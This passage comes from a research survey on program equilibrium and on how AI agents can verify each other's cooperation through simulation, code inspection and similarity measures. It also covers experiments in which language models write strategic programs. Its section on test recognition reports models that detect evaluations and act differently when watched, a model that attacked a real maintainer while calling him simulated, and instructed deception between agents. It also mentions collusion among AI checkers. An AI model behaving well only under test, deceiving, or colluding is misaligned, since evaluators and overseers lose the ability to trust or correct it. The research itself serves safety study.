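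- In a game that continues after each round with probability p, a round with t rounds before it takes place with probability pᵗ. Multiplying all payoffs by 1−p, so that they are on the scale of a single round, gives that round a weight of pᵗ(1−p). If only the last round pays, the round counts with the probability that it is the last, which is also pᵗ(1−p). The two versions therefore have the same expected payoffs.
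- Joint simulation is the version in which only the last round pays. The deepest simulation is the first round, and the real encounter is the last.

Because of this equivalence, the folk theorem for repeated games applies, which allows unfair outcomes. For example, one agent could threaten to defect forever unless the other lets itself be exploited whenever the number of simulations nested below the current one is divisible by 10. With p at 0.99, this happens about 10.5% of the time, so the first agent averages 3.10 and the second 2.69, which is still better for the second than mutual defection. Kovarik and colleagues don't expect joint simulation to make things worse in practice, because each player would have to agree to it and would do so only if it expected to gain.

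The real agents see a simulated agent's choice before they act, so that choice causally affects them. A CDT agent that might be in a simulation therefore also has a reason to cooperate, and the argument doesn't depend on logical decision theory. But the agent must care about what happens in the real game even when it is in a simulation. If each simulated agent cared only about its own simulated score, it would face an ordinary one-shot dilemma and defect.

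The scheme can also fail if the number of simulations has a known limit. Suppose the device continues with probability 0.8 but never runs more than three simulations. Agents that see three simulations know they are real and defect, and cooperation then unravels level by level down to the deepest simulation. An uncertain limit is less of a problem. Kovarik and colleagues imagine an overseer who has to pull a lever for each simulation and stops when their patience runs out, at an unpredictable point.

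Whether an agent can tell a simulation from the real choice depends on how much it interacts with the world. Kovarik and colleagues see no obstacle in principle to making the two indistinguishable, since an AI agent receives its surroundings as a stream of bits and a simulation could supply the same bits. In their practical example, Alice and Bob each want to donate to a charity if the other does too. They authorise a third person, Cecile, to donate up to $100,000 for each of them. Each gives her a program that takes a list of past donations from the nested simulations and returns an amount. If Cecile's computer is secure, neither program can detect whether its output will determine a real donation. But if the programs had to make the payments through their owners' online bank accounts, Cecile would have to build convincing copies of the banks' systems.

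### Agents that randomise unpredictably

In the 2023 model, a simulation reveals the exact action the other player will take, including the result of any random draw. In *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Sauerberg and colleagues, 2025), the simulator learns only the probability of each action. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who can predict a robot's random draws wins every time, but one who learns only that the robot plays each option a third of the time gains nothing.

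In their trust game, Alice can lend Bob $100,000, and Bob sends a robot to act for him. If the robot cooperates, Alice and Bob each make $20,000. If it defects, Bob takes Alice's $100,000. Simulating the robot costs $2,000.

Suppose the robot cooperates with probability x. Once Alice has simulated it, she can't get her $2,000 back, so she lends if 20x is at least 100(1−x), that is, if x is at least 5/6. Bob makes $20,000 with a robot that always cooperates. If Alice still lends to one that cooperates exactly 5/6 of the time, he averages $33,333, so he prefers that robot. But Alice gains nothing on average by lending to it, so simulating it would leave her $2,000 worse off. She therefore doesn't simulate, which leaves Bob with no reason to cooperate, and she doesn't lend, just as she wouldn't have without simulation.

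Kovařík and colleagues prove a general version of this for games in which the simulated player sees the simulator's move before responding, and never responds in a way that leaves both worse off than they could have been. In these games, simulation adds no equilibrium that is better for both players. The simulated player can always reduce the simulator's expected gain to what the simulator could have secured alone, so the simulator can't recover the payoff it gives up to run the simulation.

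Simulation becomes useful again if Alice can choose how far to trust Bob. Suppose she can also make a safer loan, without the robot knowing which kind she has made. If the robot cooperates, the safer loan earns Alice and Bob $10,000 each, and if it defects, Alice loses $25,000 to Bob. Alice now makes the full loan only if the robot cooperates at least 15/17 (about 88%) of the time, because below that the safer loan is better for her. At that rate, the full loan earns her about $5,900 on average, enough to cover the $2,000.

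There is then an equilibrium in which both sides gain. Bob sends the 88% robot 92% of the time and otherwise sends one that always defects. Alice simulates about 31% of the time and makes the safer loan the rest of the time. Alice averages about $3,400 and Bob about $17,200.

Simulation can also help when the players have to agree on a joint venture as well as trust each other. In games like the one with the password, unpredictable randomness is an advantage. If the first partner generates the password at random, a simulation reveals only that every password is equally likely, so the business can go ahead. Kovařík and colleagues show that in some games both players gain from simulation that reveals only the probabilities of a player's actions, but not from simulation that reveals the exact action. They also prove that determining whether simulation adds a better equilibrium to a given game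 is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can do it efficiently for every game.

The negative result depends on Alice taking the best reply to what she learns. Suppose she could instead commit to running the robot n times, with fresh random draws, and lending only if it cooperates every time. If the robot cooperates with probability x, Bob would earn xⁿ(100 − 80x) thousand dollars on average. His best robot would cooperate 62.5% of the time if Alice ran it once, and always if she ran it four or more times. With four runs, Alice would make $12,000 after paying for them. In the prisoner's dilemma, copying the result of a single run is enough, as with ε-grounded FairBot.

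Cooper and colleagues' programs can punish private randomness, so they need a way to detect it. If a simulated program reads its private random numbers, the other programs record a special symbol instead of its action. They check only whether the program reads the numbers, because no algorithm can determine in every case whether its choice depends on them.

### Language models that recognise tests

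Language models can often tell that they are being tested. In a 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, models took more covert actions, such as lying or breaking rules, when researchers removed signs of test awareness from their reasoning (The Decoder, *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*). A November 2026 study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found that six models mentioned being in an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of similar real uses (Infobae, *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan*, 2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reported that newer Claude models attacked outsiders much less often than Claude Mythos 5 in simulated security exercises. The newer models also said much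 more often that they might be in an alignment test, so the improvement may not reflect better alignment.

A model's written reasoning is an imperfect measure of what it can detect. But if we use these rates as d and f in the formula for recognising simulations, a model at the top of the test range could gain by cooperating only when it noticed a test, whatever its false-alarm rate within the reported range, while a model at the bottom could not. OpenAI says that recognition improves with each generation of models, so a simulation good enough to certify one model may not be good enough for its successor.

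We also can't correct for this by assuming that models always behave better in tests. The models in Hsu and Arnesen's study respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly guessed what the test measured, but in only 22.8% when they thought it measured resistance to malicious instructions.

Joint simulation relies on an agent cooperating when it might be in a simulation, because its choice there affects the real game. The same uncertainty may make a model behave worse if it thinks its actions in a simulation don't matter. In July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack a real software maintainer while describing the maintainer as simulated. Asking the model what it would do is no substitute for running it. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked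 separately, it said that attacking would harm a real person.

An agent that wants to certify that a language model will cooperate by running it should give it exactly the input it will receive in the actual encounter. The agent should also run the model enough times to detect occasional defection, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. This is much easier if the model only has to read the other side's program and return one action, as in Cecile's scheme, than if it also browses the web and moves money.

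## Experiments with programs and language models that can read each other

Games between programs that read each other's code are easy to run. Hobbyists have held tournaments since at least 2013, and more recently researchers have had language models write the programs.

### Tournaments of human-written programs

In 2013 Alex Mennen ran a tournament on the forum LessWrong in which 21 programs played one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. Mennen reported in *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (2013) that the top three programs ignored the opponent's code and acted at random. The scores depended heavily on luck. Three identical CooperateBots scored 24, 26 and 28, and when a participant repeated the tournament 100 times, each averaged about 26 and the original winner fell to third. The new leader cooperated with CooperateBots and otherwise waited nine seconds before defecting, so that opponents simulating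 it might run out of time.

Some entries only looked for particular words in their opponents' code. The program that came last cooperated with one defector because the defector's code contained "quine", the term for a program that reproduces its own text. It would also have cooperated with a plain DefectBot, whose code contained none of the words it checked for. The sample entry in the announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament*, ran its opponent, but only against one CooperateBot. The program that led the repeated tournament would probably have passed that test and then defected.

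In repeated games, it is more useful for a program to simulate how its opponent would react to a defection. *Followup to: Announcing the 2014 program equilibrium iterated PD tournament* describes a tournament in which eleven programs played matches of 100 rounds. The three most successful all checked whether the opponent would punish a defection, cooperated if it would and defected if it wouldn't. They tied for first place in 963 of 1,000 runs. One of the three kept its simulations short so that other programs would have time to simulate it. Its author thought that plain tit for tat would have done about as well, since few of the entries were simple enough to exploit.

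A later contest on the prediction market site Manifold limited programs to 240 characters of JavaScript. According to Manifold's *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?*, 42 of the 62 submissions were valid. Many of them based their move on the text of the opponent's code. One cooperated if the code was longer than 15 characters, and another if it contained "r = 1", the instruction to cooperate. A defector could pass either test by adding a comment. Filan, who entered the contest, told Oesterheld that such checks don't make much sense but may be better than nothing when programs have to be short and fast.

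The winner simulated its opponent's next three moves, assuming that it would itself defect. If the simulated opponent cooperated once and then retaliated twice, the winner played tit for tat. Otherwise it defected. It used its own simulator because some entries could detect the organiser's simulator and behave differently inside it. It scored 85 points and was the only program to beat the 84 that each would have earned if all had cooperated. Part of its lead came from entries written to cooperate only with particular opponents, but it would have won without them.

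The 2014 and Manifold winners verified that their opponents' cooperation depended on how the winners themselves played. They could do this only because a match had later rounds in which to retaliate. No comparable test succeeded in Mennen's one-shot tournament.

### How well language models read strategic code

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether language models can predict what a program will do. They took 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma from a public library and asked 12 models whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They repeated the test after removing comments and strategy names, and again after replacing nearly every name in the code with a meaningless string. The table gives the share of correct answers for four of the models.

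| Model | Original code | Strategy names removed | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| **o4-mini** | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| **DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step** | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| **DeepSeek-V3, answering at once** | 81.7% | 77.2% | 72.2% |
| **Mistral Small, reasoning step by step** | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| **Mistral Small, answering at once** | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

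Scrambling the names made little difference to the best models, so they were probably following the logic of the code rather than recognising well-known strategies. All the models did worse on programs that make random choices.

This ability is directly relevant to verification. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that an agent able to recognise conditional cooperation in code could then reciprocate. Their test shows that models can recognise programs that won't exploit a cooperator, which is close to the "niceness" that the inspecting program looked for. An agent also needs to know which of those programs would retaliate, and the test doesn't measure this. CooperateBot and tit for tat both cooperate for ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator, so the correct answer is "yes" for both.

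An accuracy of 88% would be useful if it carried over to real opponents. If a language model recognises 88% of clean agents and mistakes 12% of opportunists for clean ones, then on Gauthier's model of translucent agents, clean agents do better than opportunists once clean agents make up about 8% of the population. However, people wrote the programs in the library to play well against other programs, not to mislead a reader. A language model would probably make more mistakes with deliberately disguised code.

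### Language models that write programs for each other

In their main experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had two copies of Kimi-K2, an open-weight model, write programs that played each other. One game was a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The other was the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player gets 1 point for any coin, but the opponent loses 2 points if the coin is their colour, so leaving those coins alone counts as cooperation.

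Each model first described a strategy in words and then turned it into Python. The resulting program received the opponent's current code as input when it ran. After each match, both models read the other's last program and wrote a new one, for ten matches in all. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran the whole process ten times, giving the models one of three instructions:

- maximise your score
- maximise your score as cooperatively as you can, without deceiving or harming your opponent
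- maximise your score, and mislead your opponent where this helps

They report average payoffs for these games, not how often the programs cooperated. All three kinds of agent generally did best against the cooperative kind, although they exploited it only moderately. Agents allowed to deceive didn't do much better than their opponents. In the Coin Game, the agents told simply to maximise their score did best, while results in the prisoner's dilemma varied by pairing.

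A second model, GPT-4o, classified the programs. By its classification, the cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against the opponent's previous program and sometimes copied parts of it. The deceptive agents tried most often to exploit weaknesses, and only they made much use of feints. After the first match, more than 90% of programs showed some sign of responding to the opponent's last one. GPT-4o could read the plan behind each program, which the opposing model could not, so an opponent might not have spotted the feints that GPT-4o did.

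Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also tracked how much each program used its opponent's code while running. Programs did this most in the first match and much less afterwards, although the models continued to read each other's programs between matches. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler over time, and many ended up as variants of tit for tat, which does not use the opponent's code. These games therefore show models cooperating when they could inspect each other's programs, but most of that cooperation could have come from repeated play.

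In the Coin Game, a deceptive agent wrote a program that simulated its opponent in order to exploit it. The agent had noticed that the opponent always moved towards coins by a fixed rule, and it copied that rule into its next program. The program used the rule to predict the opponent's reply to each possible move, then chose the move that gave it the largest immediate lead. The agent planned to hide this calculation behind a decoy function and comments describing an ordinary rule of thumb, but the finished program contains neither, and the calculation is easy to find. The program also doesn't use the opponent's current code, so its predictions depend on the opponent still following the rule from the previous match.

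Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used replicator dynamics, a model in which strategies with above-average payoffs become more common, to see which agents would prosper in the long run. In the Coin Game, simple score maximisers took over the entire population. In the prisoner's dilemma, both an all-cooperative and an all-deceptive population were stable, and the starting mix determined which one emerged. They call these outcomes approximate program equilibria, but the calculation compares only three instructions, so it can't rule out that some other program would do better.

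In a smaller experiment, DeepSeek-V3 was asked to write programs that cooperate with opponents whose code resembles their own. Pairs of these programs, written independently, played 20 rounds in each of ten runs and cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. Two CliqueBots with different code would have cooperated much less. But the instructions also suggested cooperating at first and falling back on tit for tat when the comparison was inconclusive. Two programs that did only that would have cooperated in every round, so the programs in the experiment may have cooperated without recognising that their code was similar.

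### Programs with partial information

An agent will rarely have the complete code of a real AI system it deals with. Duclaux and colleagues studied programs that know less about each other. They took eight short programs, including CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot and CupodBot, and used the outcomes from their Lean formalization to work out how each pair would play. Their payoffs are all one point lower than those used here, which doesn't affect the results.

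At first, the programs could read each other completely. Mutual defection was still an equilibrium, but there were also equilibria in which everyone cooperated, and one in which both players cooperated 11/18 of the time. In simulations with replicator dynamics, every randomly chosen starting population reached full cooperation. In some populations, only DupocBot survived. In most, it shared the population with CooperateBot and TitForTatBot, a one-shot program that cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot.

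DupocBot was the only program to appear in every fully cooperative equilibrium, though both players could use it as rarely as 1/9 of the time. In a population of only CooperateBot and DupocBot, with a share x of DupocBot, a defector would average 4(1−x) + x points, which is no more than the 3 points for mutual cooperation if x is at least 1/3. TitForTatBot also punishes DefectBot, so it can replace some of the DupocBots, but not all of them, because another program in the set exploits TitForTatBot. The mix with the fewest DupocBots is 2/3 CooperateBot, 2/9 TitForTatBot and 1/9 DupocBot. Most members of a cooperative population can therefore do without proofs about their opponents, as long as enough others use them.

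Duclaux and colleagues then gave each program probabilities for which of the eight programs it faced, instead of the opponent's code. Each program cooperates if the opponents it would cooperate with have a combined probability of at least α, which they call its caution. For example, a program that assigns these opponents a combined probability of 70% cooperates when α is 0.6 and defects when α is 0.8. The transparency level t is the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the probabilities remove, from 0, where they give no information, to 1, where they fully identify the opponent.

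The experiments generated the probabilities in two ways. A program has trouble distinguishing opponents that act alike against most other programs in the behavioural version, and opponents whose code has a similar structure in the syntactic version. The experiments tested 101 levels of transparency with nine levels of caution.

Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency rose. With behavioural information and α at 0.8, every equilibrium at t = 0.47 was mutual defection. At t = 0.48 there was a fully cooperative equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. Below the threshold, populations settled on mutual defection, except in a few narrow ranges where they cycled. More cautious programs needed more information. When α was 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 for behavioural information and 0.07 for syntactic information, and when α was 1, programs had to know exactly which opponent they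 faced. The sharp threshold depends on an assumption about the unsettled pairings in the formalization. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still emerged at high transparency, but without a single threshold.

These thresholds don't indicate how much of a real system an agent would have to inspect. The eight programs were fixed in advance, so nobody could respond by writing a defector that looked like DupocBot. With partial information, DupocBot also loses its protection against exploitation, because it may cooperate based on a mistaken belief.

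A theorem in the same paper covers the case where both players can always replace their program with another that looks the same to the opponent but takes whatever action they want. If the opponent was going to cooperate, it still cooperates after the replacement, so a player that switches to defecting gains a point. Mutual cooperation is therefore not an equilibrium, and more generally the program game has only the same pure equilibrium outcomes as the original game. Duclaux and colleagues apply this to testing a program on a limited set of inputs. If a developer can change what the program does on all untested inputs without the tester noticing, and the real encounter involves one of them, the tests give no reason to cooperate.

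This theorem is more directly relevant to verification than the simulated populations are. What an agent learns about its opponent supports cooperation only if the agent would have learned something different about an opponent that was going to defect.

Duclaux and colleagues are interested in preventing cooperation as well as explaining it, because AI systems meant to check one another's work might collude instead. Their results suggest that designers of such checks should control how much the systems can learn about each other.

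### Agents that know only how similar they are

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) had earlier given each agent only a single number, a rough measure of how different its opponent's policy is from its own. The agent cooperates if this number is below some threshold, which in effect makes it a tolerant version of CliqueBot.

In the simplest example, the agents differ only in their thresholds, and each receives the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1. If both thresholds are 1, the reported difference never exceeds 1, so both agents always cooperate and earn 3 points. If one player lowers its agent's threshold to 0.9 to defect more often, the gap becomes 0.1, so its agent cooperates 80% of the time and the other agent 90%. The player gains 0.2 points from its own agent's defections but loses 0.3 because the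 agents are now less alike and the other agent sometimes defects too, so it ends up with 2.9.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, with a suitable measure of difference, a similarity score can support every outcome in which each player does better than it could under punishment, just as full access to code can. Under some natural conditions on the measure and the game, the best equilibrium also gives both players the same payoff, which avoids some of the unfair outcomes that Tennenholtz's folk theorem allows.

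They then tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way, using a more complex one-shot dilemma in which mutual cooperation is worth −1 to each player and mutual defection −5. When two networks started at random and took turns learning the best response to each other, they generally ended up defecting in all 26 runs. In another 28 runs, each network first learned to cooperate with copies of itself and defect against random opponents, and 26 of the 28 pairs then reached a partly cooperative equilibrium. The average payoff was about −2.77, a little closer to full cooperation than to full defection.

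The prepared networks cooperated almost fully at first, but somewhat less as they continued to train against each other. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that learning to distinguish copies from random networks may not prepare an agent for an opponent that has trained to exploit it. They report similar difficulties in Hutter (2020), the only published work they knew of on machine learning with full access to code. Hutter found that agents didn't reach cooperation if they simply learned a best response, but did if they took account of how their opponents learn.

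The networks in these experiments receive a reliable similarity score from outside, so they don't verify anything themselves. The experiments show that agents can learn to use such a score. Two AI systems would still need a trustworthy way to compute it, and the measure would have to count a small hidden exception as a large difference.

### Whether a language model has a procedure to verify

In the experiments with language models, a short program made the final choice. An agent that deals with a language model directly would have to verify how the model itself decides, which is possible only if the model decides in a reasonably stable way.

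Oesterheld, Cooper and colleagues put two kinds of questions to language models in *A dataset of questions on decision-theoretic reasoning in Newcomb-like problems* (2024). Some have an agreed answer and test whether a model understands the theories. Others have answers that decision theorists dispute, and show which theory a model favours. The models differed considerably in which theory they favoured, but their attitudes were consistent across types of question. More capable models leaned towards evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the outcome.

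These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the attacks by Mythos 5 showed that a model's answers are weak evidence of what it would do. Even if a model sincerely preferred evidential decision theory, its answers about copies could mislead someone about whether it would keep an agreement. An agent that follows this theory cooperates with a copy, as an LDT agent does, because its own cooperation is evidence that the copy will cooperate too. But in Parfit's hitchhiker it refuses to pay once it has reached the city, because it already knows it was rescued and paying is no longer evidence of that.

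The program-writing experiment gives some evidence that a model's behaviour depends on its instructions. Every match was between two copies of Kimi-K2, and all three instructions told the model to maximise its score. Adding permission to mislead produced feints and more attempts at exploitation. Instructions also affect how well a model can judge others. Mistral Small's accuracy at predicting programs nearly doubled when it had to reason step by step. Two systems that run the same model may therefore differ in how they treat an opponent and in whether they can recognise a cooperative one. To certify such a system, an agent needs to know the system's instructions as well as its weights.

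Although Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's agents were copies, their experiment doesn't test whether a model cooperates with a copy because it reasons as an LDT agent would. The matches lasted ten rounds, so even a model that followed CDT could have had reason to write a reciprocating program. The instructions printed in the paper also don't identify the opponent as the same model. A more informative test would use a single round and change only what the model is told about its opponent. A model that cooperated with a copy but defected against an unrelated program would be treating the copy's choice as linked to its own, while one that cooperated equally often with both might have learned to be agreeable.

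A model can avoid much of this difficulty by submitting a program to play for it, as people do in Tennenholtz's game. The other side then has to examine only the program. The model doesn't need a stable decision procedure, as long as it can't replace the program before the encounter or override the program's choice.
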